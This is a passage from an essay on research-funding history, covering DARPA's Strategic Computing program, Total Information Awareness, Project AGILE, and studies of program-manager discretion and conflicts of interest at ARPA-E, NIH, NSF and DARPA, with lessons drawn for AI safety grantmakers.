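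Kahn and Cooper left within a few months of each other in 1985, and so did Lynn Conway, whom DARPA had hired to carry out the plan. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, thought AI still lacked some basic ideas and that no amount of money could produce them. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. He ended the vehicle program and put more of the money into parallel computers, which use many processors at once. Spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

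DARPA thus cut some of the weakest parts itself, using the same kind of discretion that had created them. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed Schwartz measurements of three years' progress, he told them he saw no progress. He still raised the budgets for speech recognition and the university's robot van, but he cut expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human experts. The outcome depended heavily on who was director, since someone else might have spared expert systems or kept the land vehicle.

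By 1993 the results were mixed:

| Part of the program | Result |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition and language understanding | Met or exceeded the 1983 goals |
| Parallel computers | Worked, but were hard to program |
| Expert systems | No general-purpose version, but useful in planning |
| Computer vision | Could not reliably make sense of a scene |
| Naval planning | Two systems in use |
| Pilot's assistant | Canceled after producing some useful components |
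| Self-driving vehicle | Canceled, though research continued on Carnegie Mellon's vans |

Defenders of the program point to DART, a logistics planner that the military used in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report a claim that its contribution justified everything the program had spent on AI. *ARPA and SCI*, a long review of their book, cites a stronger claim by Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, that DART repaid 30 years of the agency's AI funding within months. As director, Reis had an obvious interest in saying so. The review also argues that the failed vehicle led to DARPA's robot car races in the 2000s, which led to Waymo's driverless taxis. That is plausible, but a success that took decades and a lot of outside funding does little to justify the original schedule.

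Roland and Shiman conclude that the program failed because its parts never connected. *ARPA and SCI* puts less blame on the managers and more on the technology. The review is more convincing on expert systems, because the faster computers did arrive and the software still couldn't use them to reason much better. Funding AI research in 1983 was a reasonable bet, but promising Congress a working vehicle on a fixed date was an avoidable error. Brooks and Everett had pointed out this error early enough for DARPA to change the plan.

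DARPA never explained the outcome to Congress. It dropped the name and the goal of machine intelligence, moved on to "high performance computing," and did not release a plan for a second phase. Roland and Shiman think Congress should require a review after any program this large. Tether later said, "No one remembers the failure," and according to *"Imaginary Weapons," Whole Lotta Fun* (2006), he added that this lets DARPA "try again and again." But forgetting failures also makes it harder for the next manager to learn why the last attempt failed.

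### Total Information Awareness and the Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 Congress and the Pentagon's leaders stopped two DARPA projects before anyone knew whether they worked. Both came from the Information Awareness Office, which DARPA had set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001. John Poindexter, who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, ran the office. A jury had convicted him of deceiving Congress about secret arms sales to Iran, but an appeals court overturned the convictions.

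Total Information Awareness was meant to help analysts find terrorist plots by searching for patterns in records of travel, purchases, phone calls and other activities. The project itself had a budget of roughly $10 million for 2003, and DARPA wanted to double it the following year. When newspapers described the plan in late 2002, civil liberties groups and politicians of both parties objected that the government would watch everyone.

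There was also a technical objection that even accurate software would flag far more innocent people than plotters. If 1,000 people in a country of 300 million were planning attacks, software that classified 99% of people correctly would flag 990 of the plotters, along with about 3 million innocent people. DARPA hoped to do much better by combining many kinds of records, and nobody had yet shown that it couldn't.

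DARPA replied that it was developing tools and would not collect files on Americans. It tested the tools on invented data or on data that agencies could already use legally, and it also funded research on protecting privacy. In May 2003 it renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness. Congress had already restricted the project, and that September it closed most of the office. The journalist Shane Harris later reported that some of the work had moved to the intelligence agencies, where the public could see less of it, and that the privacy research had stopped.

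The Policy Analysis Market was much smaller. The DARPA program that Michael Foster managed had spent less than $1 million on it. Traders would have bought and sold contracts on political, military and economic events in the Middle East, and the prices would have served as forecasts. If a contract pays $1 when a government falls and trades at 30 cents, traders collectively think the chance of that is about 30%.

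On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced DARPA's Policy Analysis Market as a market for betting on terrorism. Its website had listed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as an example of an event traders could bet on. The Pentagon canceled the market the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible for it, soon resigned.

Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market, argued that critics had misunderstood it, since it would have dealt mainly with broad trends and the stakes would have been too small for a terrorist to make much money. He later reviewed more than 500 news articles about the project and found that the better-informed ones were more favorable. Hanson isn't a neutral judge of his own project, but he has a good case that one day was too short to evaluate it. Commercial markets have since let people bet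 on wars, which is still controversial.

Neither project got a fair test, so it would be wrong to count either as a refuted idea or even a lost bet. Their managers erred in treating public consent as something they could deal with later. Reviewers from computer science or economics might well have missed this problem, since the people most likely to object were outside both fields. Poindexter's history made the problem worse. A funder that chooses managers only for their ideas and energy can end up with someone the public has good reason not to trust with its private records.

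### Project AGILE

In the 1960s, the people harmed by a DARPA program had much less power to stop it. William Godel, a senior official at the agency, started Project AGILE in 1961 to help South Vietnam fight communist guerrillas. Its staff tested rifles, surveillance methods and chemicals that killed crops and stripped leaves from trees. The Air Force then sprayed nearly 20 million gallons of herbicide over the country between 1962 and 1971. Much of it was Agent Orange, which contained dioxin, a poison that researchers have since linked to several cancers.

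The herbicides would have met a technical milestone based on the percentage of leaves removed, even though they destroyed people's food and put their health at risk. Supporters said that clearing the forest would protect soldiers from ambush. They could also fairly say that President Kennedy and the military, rather than one research manager, decided to spray on such a scale. Scientists outside the government campaigned against the spraying for years before it stopped. Godel went to prison for misusing government money, not for his role in the spraying.

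Some AI safety grants, though very different from herbicides, also affect people who never applied for a grant. A grantmaker might fund a campaign for a new law, or safety research that also helps companies build more powerful systems. Technical reviewers can judge whether the research is sound, but they may know little about whether the people affected would accept the risk.

A foundation would also be harder to stop than DARPA. Herrmannsfeldt could take his complaint about the hafnium program to reporters and weapons scientists, and Congress could then refuse to fund it. Critics of a private foundation can publish their objections, but only its donors, board and managers can cut off a grant. A similar program at a foundation could continue for as long as those few people believed in it.

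## What grant records show about discretion and peer review

The programs described so far were all interesting enough for someone to write about. An agency's grant records also cover forgotten projects and sometimes rejected applications. DARPA doesn't ask outside experts to score proposals, but ARPA-E does, and it has let researchers see the scores.

ARPA-E lets its program directors disregard reviewers' scores. Congress wrote this freedom into the agency's founding law, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). The agency's director makes the final decision but nearly always follows the program director's recommendation. A researcher can therefore compare the projects ARPA-E funded with those it would have funded if it had followed its reviewers' scores.

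Goldstein and Kearney made this comparison in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024). Both are among the four people who proposed the "ARPA model," and Kearney invests for a venture capital firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded. These ties are a reason to read their conclusions carefully, although they publish the numbers needed to check them.

### How often directors overrode the scores

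Goldstein and Kearney collected proposals that ARPA-E received from 2009 to 2015. Most had two to four outside reviewers, who gave marks from 1 to 5 for the project's likely impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Goldstein and Kearney combined each reviewer's marks into one overall score. They excluded open calls, in which several program directors chose together. That left 1,216 proposals to 33 programs, and ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals.

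Goldstein and Kearney call a selected project "promoted" if it would have lost under a strict ranking. In 2010, for example, ARPA-E asked for electric car batteries that would cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800–1,200. It received 74 full proposals and selected nine, according to Goldstein and Kearney's data, though they also mention ten funded teams. They ranked all 74 by average score. Any selected proposal outside the top nine was promoted, and each one took the place of a "demoted" proposal in the top nine.

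The program director's choices fell somewhere between following the scores, which would have put all nine above the line, and choosing at random, which would have put only about one there (9 × 9/74 ≈ 1.1). New Things Under the Sun describes a chart of the battery proposals in which many of the funded ones are well outside the top by average score. More of the funded ones are near the top when the chart orders proposals by their single highest score instead.

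Goldstein and Kearney then applied this method to 165 projects that had ended by December 2015 and cost $393 million in total. When they ranked proposals by average score, 55% of the projects were promoted. The share was 52% when they used the lowest score and 47% when they used the highest. Random selection would have produced about 69%, so the directors' choices were related to the scores, but only loosely.

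Directors also differed widely in how much they used discretion. An earlier analysis of the same agency, the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, modeled which projects each program would have funded by going down the ranking until its money ran out. By that method, 49% of projects were selected through discretion, but the share ranged from about 30% in one program to 91% in another.

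The 55% probably overstates how bold the directors were, because it treats a proposal that finished just below the line the same as one that finished near the bottom. If the battery scores followed a bell curve with the same average and spread as ARPA-E's scores in general, the 9th and 18th proposals would be only about 0.3 points apart. Reviewers of the same proposal typically differed enough that an average of three scores could easily be off by 0.4 points. Three different reviewers might have put the 18th proposal above the 9th, so a director who preferred the 18th was hardly defying expert opinion.

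The scores also cover only the last stage of selection. Applicants usually sent a short concept paper first, and ARPA-E encouraged 19% of them to write a full proposal, according to the National Academies. Reviewers commented on the concept papers too, but Goldstein and Kearney's comparison starts with the full proposals, so it can't show whether the most unusual ideas had already been screened out.

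### Which proposals the directors preferred

An extra point of average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking. Average scores explained only 13% of the variation in which proposals won, and even that figure includes variation from differences in how many proposals each program could fund.

Program directors seemed to care much more about a proposal's best score than its worst. When Goldstein and Kearney considered both together, an extra point on the highest score made selection 16 percentage points more likely. An extra point on the lowest score made it less than 3 percentage points more likely, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By these estimates, the disputed proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 1 would have been more likely to be selected than the one with three 4s.

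This looks like the champions rule that venture capital firms use for young startups. But 47% of the projects were promoted even when proposals were ranked by their highest score, so the directors were not simply looking for the most enthusiastic reviewer. Goldstein and Kearney interviewed nine current and former staff, and several directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments. They might discount a reviewer who knew little about the topic or who marked everyone harshly. They also wanted a variety of approaches. The battery program, for example, funded new materials, new manufacturing methods and designs without lithium.

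Reviewers' marks for impact and technical merit helped predict which proposals directors chose, but their marks for the team's qualifications and management plan did so little or not at all. Directors may have thought they could judge people better than the reviewers, or planned to fix a weak management plan themselves once the project began. A funder with no time to supervise its grants would have less reason to ignore the marks for team and management.

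Goldstein and Kearney also counted words in the reviewers' comments. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" were more likely to win than others with the same average score. If one reviewer in three used the word, the chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher. They take this as a sign that discretion brings more creative research into the portfolio. But they tested 15 words, and only 2% of reviews used "creative". Even if none of the words mattered, 15 independent tests would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one result this strong. There is much more evidence for the preference for proposals with a champion.

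These are all correlations. A program director who never looked at the scores might still have chosen many proposals with a high top score, because the director and the enthusiastic reviewer noticed the same strengths.

### Whether the promoted projects did worse

To assess the directors' choices, Goldstein and Kearney looked for three early signs of progress: publications, patent applications and "market engagement," which includes raising private money, forming a company and selling a product. They compared promoted projects with the rest, adjusting for program, award size and type of organization. In the table, "promoted" means promoted by average score. The last column gives a rough 95% range for the true difference, calculated from their standard errors.

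| Result | All 165 projects | Difference for promoted projects | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 points | −14 to +20 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4.2 points | −10 to +18 |

The ranges are too wide to support Goldstein and Kearney's firm conclusion that promoted projects did equally well on average. The data are consistent with promoted projects being anywhere from 20 points less likely to 25 points more likely to lead to a patent application. The figures do rule out that most promoted projects failed, since far fewer would then have produced anything.

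The results were worse for projects promoted by lowest score, meaning that at least one reviewer had been fairly harsh. These projects were 14 points less likely than the others to lead to a patent application, and 11 points less likely to show any of the three signs of progress. Goldstein and Kearney treat these results as exceptions among 15 comparisons, and one or two such results could well be chance. But the harsh reviewers may sometimes have found a real problem.

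The study's main weakness is that nobody knows what the demoted projects would have achieved, and a larger sample would not fix this. Suppose 42% of the promoted projects and 42% of the high-scoring projects that directors kept led to patent applications. The directors improved on the ranking if only 30% of the demoted projects would have done so, but did worse than the ranking if 55% would have. Goldstein and Kearney followed only funded projects, so their data would be identical in both cases.

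We would also expect equal results if the scores didn't predict how projects turned out. In that case, a lottery among the full proposals might have done as well as the directors did. New Things Under the Sun calls it notable that promoted projects kept up, because higher scores usually go with more publications and patents. If ARPA-E's scores were predictive too, the directors must have spotted strengths in the low-scoring projects that made up for their scores.

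The results are also early, since even the oldest projects had started only six years before the data ended. Goldstein and Kearney expect that projects chosen by discretion may eventually vary more, with more failures and more big winners. That would be a strong argument for discretion, but the records cannot yet confirm it.

The National Academies published a new evaluation of ARPA-E in August 2026. Their news release about it, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, recommends that Congress keep funding the agency reliably. Companies that grew out of ARPA-E projects have raised $15.2 billion from private investors, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. Grist reports that funded projects were much more likely than rejected ones to get patents and further investment.

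This is good news for ARPA-E, but it is little guide to how the agency should choose projects. A comparison of funded and rejected projects mixes the quality of the choices with the effect of the money. If the money helped, the funded projects would do better whether the agency had picked them by score, by discretion or by lot. Still, the evaluation shows that researchers can follow applicants after a rejection. The rejected group probably includes many of the demoted proposals. Someone with access to the scores could identify them and fill part of the gap in Goldstein and Kearney's study, although the demoted teams would still have lacked ARPA-E's money.

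### What directors did once projects were running

The initial choice of projects matters less if a director can stop bad ones early. In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal data and found that directors often changed projects along the way, especially their schedules, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer early results than uncut projects of similar final size.

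Goldstein and Kearney argue that active management limits the risk of bold choices. The directors seem to have known which projects were struggling. But cuts can disrupt a team, so the directors' cuts may have caused some of the weak results.

Outright cancellation was rare. The National Academies report that ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%. They describe all 440 as completed, but elsewhere count only 234 completed projects. If 234 is the right total, the rate was about 11%, close to Reinhardt's 10% for DARPA. If the cancelled projects had already spent half their money, ending them saved roughly 3–5% of the agency's budget, which would fund few extra attempts.

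Directors adjusted projects much more often than they ended them. Each quarter they rated every project green, yellow or red. A red rating meant the team had missed a major milestone and might not recover. Directors gave that rating in only 7% of quarters, and about a third of red projects had improved by the next quarter. ARPA-E doesn't automatically end a project after two red ratings in a row, so a director can wait if, for instance, a lead researcher is ill. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. The average project also gained half a year and $0.2 million. This suggests that directors used their power mostly to help teams recover, and seldom to move money from weak projects to strong ones.

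ARPA-E's records are also relevant to the argument about short terms, because about 70% of projects changed program director at least once. The National Academies found no sign that this hurt them. Projects that changed director were no more likely to end early or finish on a red rating, and they were more likely to lead to a patent application. The patent result may be misleading, because extended projects have more time both to change directors and to apply for patents. Even so, if losing the person who designed a program did serious damage, some of it should have shown up in the ratings.

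ARPA-E has sometimes supervised projects less closely than its rules suggest. Under its policy, program directors should visit each project at least twice a year. The Energy Department's inspector general reviewed 20 awards for *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026) and found that ARPA-E had made no visits for seven of them and could not document the visits it said it had made for two more. Staff blamed COVID-19 and a government shutdown, and said that some software projects hardly needed a visit. The auditors did not choose the awards at random, so the share across all awards could be higher or lower. But a foundation that wants to copy active management should plan for the staff time, since even an agency that trains its directors to do it has fallen short.

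### Fellowships where the reviewers did better

Evidence from the NIH points the other way. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, followed 14,276 people who applied between 1996 and 2008 for fellowships for early-career scientists, worth about $60,000 each. Outside scientists scored each application. Staff at one of the NIH's institutes then met, argued for the applicants they preferred and agreed on a list, which the institute's director or a delegate approved.

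If an institute awarded ten fellowships in a round, Ginther and Heggeness would call an applicant who ranked eighth and got nothing "skipped," and one who ranked thirteenth and got a fellowship "reached." Judging by the sizes of the groups they compared, there were about 1,270 people in each category, while about 7,790 won fellowships in the order of their scores. Staff therefore departed from the ranking for about 14% of fellowships, compared with 55% at ARPA-E.

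Ginther and Heggeness then checked who had won an NIH research grant, a common sign that a scientist has become independent, by 2015. They counted only grants won at least four years after the application, and used statistical matching to compare people of similar age, background, field and training. The reached applicants were 5.1 percentage points less likely than the skipped ones to have won a grant. About 27% of all fellowship winners won one.

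The reached applicants did worse than the skipped ones, even though only the reached applicants had received fellowships. Other comparisons in the study suggest that a fellowship helps a career, so the reviewers' advantage may have been larger than 5.1 points. At face value, a 5.1-point gap means that about 65 more of the 1,270 disputed fellowships could have gone to future grant winners.

This result depends on how the applicants are matched, however. When Ginther and Heggeness used a different method, the gap between reached and skipped applicants shrank to 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so it could be due to chance. They describe the two sets of results as similar, which is fair for several of their comparisons but not for this one.

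The test is also somewhat circular, because peer reviewers had a large say in who later won NIH grants. If reviewers in a field share the same tastes, the early reviewers' scores will predict the later reviewers' choices, whether or not either group can recognize important work. An institute might also have chosen a lower-scored applicant because few people were studying a particular disease. If that person made a useful discovery at a drug company, the study would count them as someone who never won a grant.

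Some skipped applicants may have been bound to succeed anyway. One NIH institute says it considers an applicant's other research support when making awards. Staff who followed that policy might have passed over a very strong candidate who already had funding. This would have been a sensible use of discretion, but it would look like a mistake in Ginther and Heggeness's data, because they matched applicants on many characteristics but not on other funding offers.

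The two agencies were using discretion for quite different jobs:

| | ARPA-E | NIH fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| Who departed from the scores | One program director, usually | A group of institute staff |
| What they chose | Projects for a program the director had designed | People at the start of a research career |
| Typical award | $2.4 million | About $60,000 |
| Awards that departed from the ranking | 55% | About 14% |
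| Results measured | Publications, patents and commercial progress | Later NIH research grants |
| Could researchers follow rejected high scorers? | No | Yes |

Ginther and Heggeness conclude that the NIH should fund applicants in order of their review scores until the money runs out. Their evidence is too weak for so general a rule, but unlike Goldstein and Kearney, they had information about rejected applicants. They also studied a kind of grant that AI safety funders often make. A foundation that pays for someone's fellowship or career change is doing work closer to the NIH's than to ARPA-E's, because it has no technical target for the grant to meet and no competing designs to balance. For these grants, the limited evidence favors outside reviewers.

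### Permission that staff didn't use

The NSF let its program managers spend up to 5% of their budgets on exploratory grants without outside review, but they spent only about 0.6%. Over 16 years they made about 5,000 of these grants, worth $284 million in total. Applicants wrote only a few pages and could receive up to $200,000 over two years.

The grants seem to have worked well. New Things Under the Sun describes a 2013 evaluation by Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander, who surveyed recipients and program managers and checked citations. About two-thirds of recipients had used their results to apply for a larger NSF grant, and about 80% of those who had heard back got one. Wagner and Alexander linked around 10% of the projects to transformational research, while an NSF report had suggested that about 3% of research should be transformational.

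That comparison favors the program, because recipients and managers helped to judge their own work and the two percentages come from different methods. New Things Under the Sun also suggests that such a high success rate could mean the managers were choosing safe projects. Only a quarter of recipients said an extremely important reason for choosing this type of grant was that a review panel would find their idea too risky, too new or too controversial. Many of the others may have wanted money quickly for work that a panel would have approved.

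In 2009 the NSF replaced the program with two others, one for urgent research and one for untested ideas, called EAGER. Staff used them somewhat more than the old program. But according to the Good Science Project, a group that argues for changes in how governments fund science, *Science* reported in 2014 that EAGER was spending only a fifth of what some senior officials wanted. Officials said that many program officers were uncomfortable choosing grants without outside reviewers. In 2021 the NSF made fewer EAGER awards than in any year since 2010.

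The Good Science Project blames the NSF's culture. Everyone at the agency agrees that peer review is good, so a program officer who skips it can expect a colleague to question the decision. If the grant turned out badly, the officer would take the blame alone instead of sharing it with a panel. The Good Science Project thinks leaders must tell staff that they are expected, not just allowed, to use their discretion.

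Workload may also be part of the explanation. The average exploratory grant was about $57,000, roughly a tenth of the average NSF award to MIT. A program manager who moved $1 million into exploratory grants would have had to find and approve about 18 of them. Even a bold manager might have preferred to fund two ordinary projects and let a panel do most of the reading. The 5% was also only a limit, so managers were free to spend less.

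ARPA-E avoided these problems by making discretion part of its program directors' normal job. They can fund a low-scoring proposal without a special procedure, but they have to explain their choices to skeptical colleagues whether or not they follow the reviewers. An AI safety foundation that gives cautious staff a small "high-risk" budget and changes nothing else is more likely to repeat the NSF's experience than ARPA-E's.

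### What a decisive comparison would need

In their study of journal editors, Card and DellaVigna could count citations to rejected papers because economists often post drafts online. They also used the differences in strictness between editors. Two similar papers may get different decisions because one went to a lenient editor, which helps separate an editor's judgment from the benefit of appearing in a famous journal. A funder could create the same conditions by assigning applications to program officers at random and tracking all the applicants they reject.

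An experiment would be better still. Reviewers and a program director would each choose from the same proposals without seeing the other's list. The funder would fund every project they both chose. It would then pair the director's remaining choices with the reviewers' and toss a coin to decide which project in each pair to fund. Years later, judges who did not know who had picked each project would compare the results. This would show what some of the projects the director passed over could achieve with funding, which ARPA-E's records cannot.

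The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 7.5% of the reviewers' choices became major successes and 15% of the director's did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the funder would need about 280 disputed projects chosen by the reviewers and 280 chosen by the director. At ARPA-E's average of $2.4 million, those 560 projects would cost about $1.3 billion, nearly a third of everything the agency has spent since 2009. If the true rates were 10% and 12%, the funder would need about 3,800 of each. Counting successes could still favor the wrong selection method if one project turned out to be worth more than all the others together.

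Ginther and Heggeness propose a different experiment, which would randomly assign review panels to three groups. In one, staff could depart from the scores as they pleased. In another, they could do so only under written rules, and would have to record each departure. In the third, a lottery would choose among the applications with the best scores. This would show whether the staff's choices are better than chance, but not whether they are better than strict peer review, because none of the groups would fund applications in order of score. A fourth group that did so would be easy to add.

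Funders have been reluctant to try anything like this, but New Zealand's Health Research Council puts 2% of its budget into "explorer grants" of about $100,000. It checks that short proposals are eligible and then funds them at random until the money runs out. In a survey of applicants, the winners supported the lottery, but Ginther and Heggeness note that the survey did not examine whether the research was any good.

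AI safety funders could run such an experiment more cheaply than ARPA-E, because many of their grants are small. If a typical grant were $100,000, the 560 disputed projects would cost $56 million, much of which a large foundation would probably have spent on similar grants anyway. Agreeing in advance on what counts as a success would be harder. A foundation that could not agree on that might still ask outsiders to score its applications and let its staff overrule them, as ARPA-E already does, and then check on the rejected applicants five years later.

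## Whether program managers favor people they know

ARPA-E's records show how often program directors overrode the reviewers, but the scores can't fully explain why. A director who prefers a low-scoring proposal might know something good about the team or might be helping a friend. The same doubt applies to DARPA, which hires many of its program managers from the companies and universities it funds.

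Suppose a manager leaves a robotics company for DARPA and then gives the company a contract. The manager may know from working there that its engineers are better than outsiders realize. Or the manager may be relying on a record that anyone could look up, such as the company's patents. The third possibility is favoritism toward old colleagues. These explanations predict different results:

| Reason for the award | Results compared with all other performers | Results compared with performers that have a similar record |
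|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Better | Better |
| Visible record | Better | About the same |
| Favoritism | Better or worse | Worse |

### What DARPA's payments show

In *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (2025), still a preliminary draft, Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy tried to find out which explanation fits. They used freedom-of-information requests to get records of DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019, and matched them with patents and managers' biographies. Each of the resulting 8,139 observations covers one performer's work on one project under one manager in one year.

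In the draft, a performer counts as "connected" if the program manager used to work or study there. For example, Matt Turek worked at the software company Kitware from 2007 to 2017 and then joined DARPA. Kitware received money in 2018 for a project he managed, so it counts as connected on that project and on any project it starts later, whoever manages it. It counts as unconnected on a project it finished in 2014. Kitware is only an illustration, and nothing in the draft suggests that Turek did anything wrong.

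From 2012 to 2016, the 127 connected performers received an average of $19.9 million, compared with $4.3 million for the 1,372 unconnected ones. Much of the gap is because connected performers worked on more projects. They received about 28% more per project per year than unconnected performers, after adjusting for the manager, the year and the type of research.

Connected performers also applied for more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. The table gives their approximate advantage over the next three years, calculated from the draft's regressions. The last column adjusts for earlier patents or citations, and in some versions for whether DARPA had funded the performer before.

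| Result within three years | Connected performers' advantage | After adjusting for past record |
|---|---|---|
| All patent applications | 170% | 9–17% |
| Citations to those patents | 234% | 17–27% |
| Patent applications in the project's industry | 25% | 5–10% |
| Citations to those patents | 38% | 10–16% |

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that managers have private knowledge, and say that adjusting for past performance makes little difference. That is true of funding, where the advantage only falls from 28% to about 27%, but not of patents. Visible past performance accounts for most of the patent gap, so private knowledge could explain at most the rest.

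Even that part is uncertain, because connected performers had more money to spend. Among projects whose industry is known, they received about 15–21% more money and applied for 5–10% more patents in that industry. A company's patents come from all its research, so comparing these figures gives only a rough measure of value for money. But it gives little reason to think DARPA got more per dollar from connected performers.

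The evidence for private knowledge looks strongest for privately owned companies, which publish less about themselves. Connected private companies applied for about a third more patents in the project's industry than unconnected private companies with similar records, and received about 65% more money. Connected and unconnected universities had similar results. But the private group includes both startups and large research organizations such as SRI International, which received $255 million, so some of the difference may be due to size.

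Organization size confounds the whole comparison. A company with 50,000 engineers is more likely than a startup to have once employed a DARPA manager, and more likely to win DARPA contracts, even if nobody favors it. Thirty organizations, each among DARPA's 20 largest recipients at some point, received 52% of the money. Once a former employee or student of one of these organizations has managed one of its projects, every project it starts afterward counts as connected. The draft's "connected" group therefore consists partly of large organizations with a long history at DARPA.

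### The placebo test

Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to address this problem by looking at projects already under way when a performer first became connected. In 2018, for example, Kitware was working on Turek's project and on an older one under a different manager. If connected companies do well only because they are good companies, Kitware should do well on the older project too. Across the sample, performers on these older projects did no better than the rest. Ebrahimi and colleagues take this as evidence that managers know which projects suit their former employers.

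But they count patents by company and can't trace a patent to a particular project. Kitware's total number of patents after 2018 is the same for every Kitware project. Restricting the count to a project's industry distinguishes two projects only if they belong to different industries.

The results for patents in the project's industry are also very imprecise. Performers on these older projects could have had anything from a third fewer patents than the rest to three times as many. These figures also seem to contain a mistake. The draft reports an average of 3.6 patents in the project's industry, so the average of log(1 + patents) can't be higher than about 1.5, but the table of placebo results gives it as 2.3. Ebrahimi and colleagues may have accidentally counted all of each company's patents, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

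### How favoritism could go unnoticed

Patents are a poor measure of what the Pentagon wants from DARPA, because a company may keep its best military work secret and may patent things the military never uses. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore also counted later Defense Department contracts. Connected performers won 11–26% more contracts, though their contracts weren't worth more in total after adjusting for past contracts. Contracts are closer to military use than patents are, but contacts that help a company at DARPA might also help it win contracts elsewhere in the Pentagon.

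Good average results can also hide individual favors. Suppose a manager funds five proposals from a former employer. Four deserve the money and lead to ten patents each. The fifth is a favor that leads to none and displaces an outsider's proposal that would have led to six. The former employer still averages eight patents a project. If everyone else averages five, the manager appears to have chosen well, even though one award was a favor.

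To detect favoritism, a researcher would have to compare the weakest proposals a manager funded from their former employer with the best ones the manager rejected, but DARPA's payment records include only the winners. The draft is some evidence against managers routinely funding incompetent friends, but it doesn't rule out that they give friends the benefit of the doubt.

### Reviewers who are both better informed and biased

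In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied a similar question at the NIH, trying to measure reviewers' knowledge and bias separately. Reviewers were both better informed and more biased about proposals in their own area. The benefits of their expertise were at least as large as the harm from their bias, and Li concludes that the NIH might fund worse research if it insisted on impartial reviewers.

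A DARPA manager could likewise understand a former employer unusually well and still be biased toward it. But Li's result doesn't show how large each effect is at DARPA. Li studied reviewers who worked in the same area as the applicants, which is a weaker tie than having worked for them. An NIH reviewer also sits on a panel whose other members can outvote a biased reviewer, while a DARPA manager usually leads the selection.

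Bias may also do harm that doesn't appear in award records. Li told Jessica Love in *When the Experts Are Biased* that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their work and applications. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Li worried that students outside the right networks might never enter a field that looks like a club. This could matter in AI safety, a small field that funders want more people to join.

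### DARPA's safeguards

DARPA's main safeguard is to keep managers out of decisions where they have a conflict of interest. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's Ethics Program Met Federal Government Standards* (2013), an audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, describes the rules at the time. Employees had to disclose their financial interests and could not take part in decisions that affected those interests. They also had to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving it. A supervisor could make an exception if the government's need for the employee outweighed the appearance of bias.

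The auditors examined the files of 40 of DARPA's 204 senior employees and found 53 documents about possible conflicts of interest. In 30, employees withdrew from matters in which they had a financial interest. In nine more, they withdrew because they were looking for a job with a company involved. Supervisors ruled on another nine cases, giving the matter to someone else in five and letting the employee continue in four.

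Researchers on loan from a university had a looser rule. Until April 2010, they had to avoid all work involving their university. After that, they could do some work involving it, but could not take part in decisions that affected it, such as evaluating its proposals, or manage a program in which it had a contract.

Rules also limited where managers could work after they left. A manager who had a major role in awarding a company more than $10 million generally could not take a job there for a year, although a division of the company that made different products could hire them.

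Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute some awards to a manager's private knowledge, but their data show who managed a project, and a manager who had stepped aside under these rules might not have chosen all the performers. Someone else may have made some of those awards.

The audit also looked into a complaint from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, about the defense company BAE Systems. POGO named eight people who had worked for one DARPA office between 2002 and 2010. Seven had previously worked for BAE or a company it bought, and two went to BAE afterward. The auditors reviewed 12 calls for proposals that BAE had answered and in which at least one of the eight had taken part. They found no undue influence.

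The auditors reached this conclusion mostly by checking paperwork, which was incomplete. In two of the 12 cases, the program manager was the only member of the review panel who hadn't signed a conflict-of-interest statement. DARPA had also let three of the employees work on matters involving BAE despite apparent conflicts. POGO had alleged that BAE won more than its share of contracts, but the auditors didn't check this because they had seen no sign of bias. A better test would have been to compare BAE's success rate when its former employees took part in the selection with its rate when they didn't.

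### Regina Dugan and RedXDefense

Handing a decision to someone else is harder when the person with the conflict runs the agency. Regina Dugan, one of the two directors who approved DARPA's RNA vaccine program, had founded and run RedXDefense, a company that made equipment for detecting explosives. By the time she became DARPA's director in July 2009, the agency had awarded the company nearly $4 million. In 2011 *Wired* reported that RedXDefense still owed her $250,000. POGO's *Pentagon Watchdog Should Investigate DARPA Conflicts* (2011) then asked for an investigation.

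Dugan had formally withdrawn from matters involving RedXDefense, and her deputy, Kaigham Gabriel, made decisions about the company. But the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* found that she kept using the company's sales material in briefings to senior military officers. According to this material, the best way to stop roadside bombs was to find the people making them, which RedXDefense's products were supposed to help with. She showed the company's copyrighted diagrams and repeated its slogan, "Shoot the archer, not the arrow."

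In September 2009 she briefed Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, who ran the Pentagon's effort against roadside bombs. Metz told investigators that she made her conflict of interest clear and referred him to Gabriel for anything to do with the company. But Gabriel received an email the same day saying that Metz wanted a copy of the "Red-X briefing," and Metz told his staff to look again at what the company had offered them years before.

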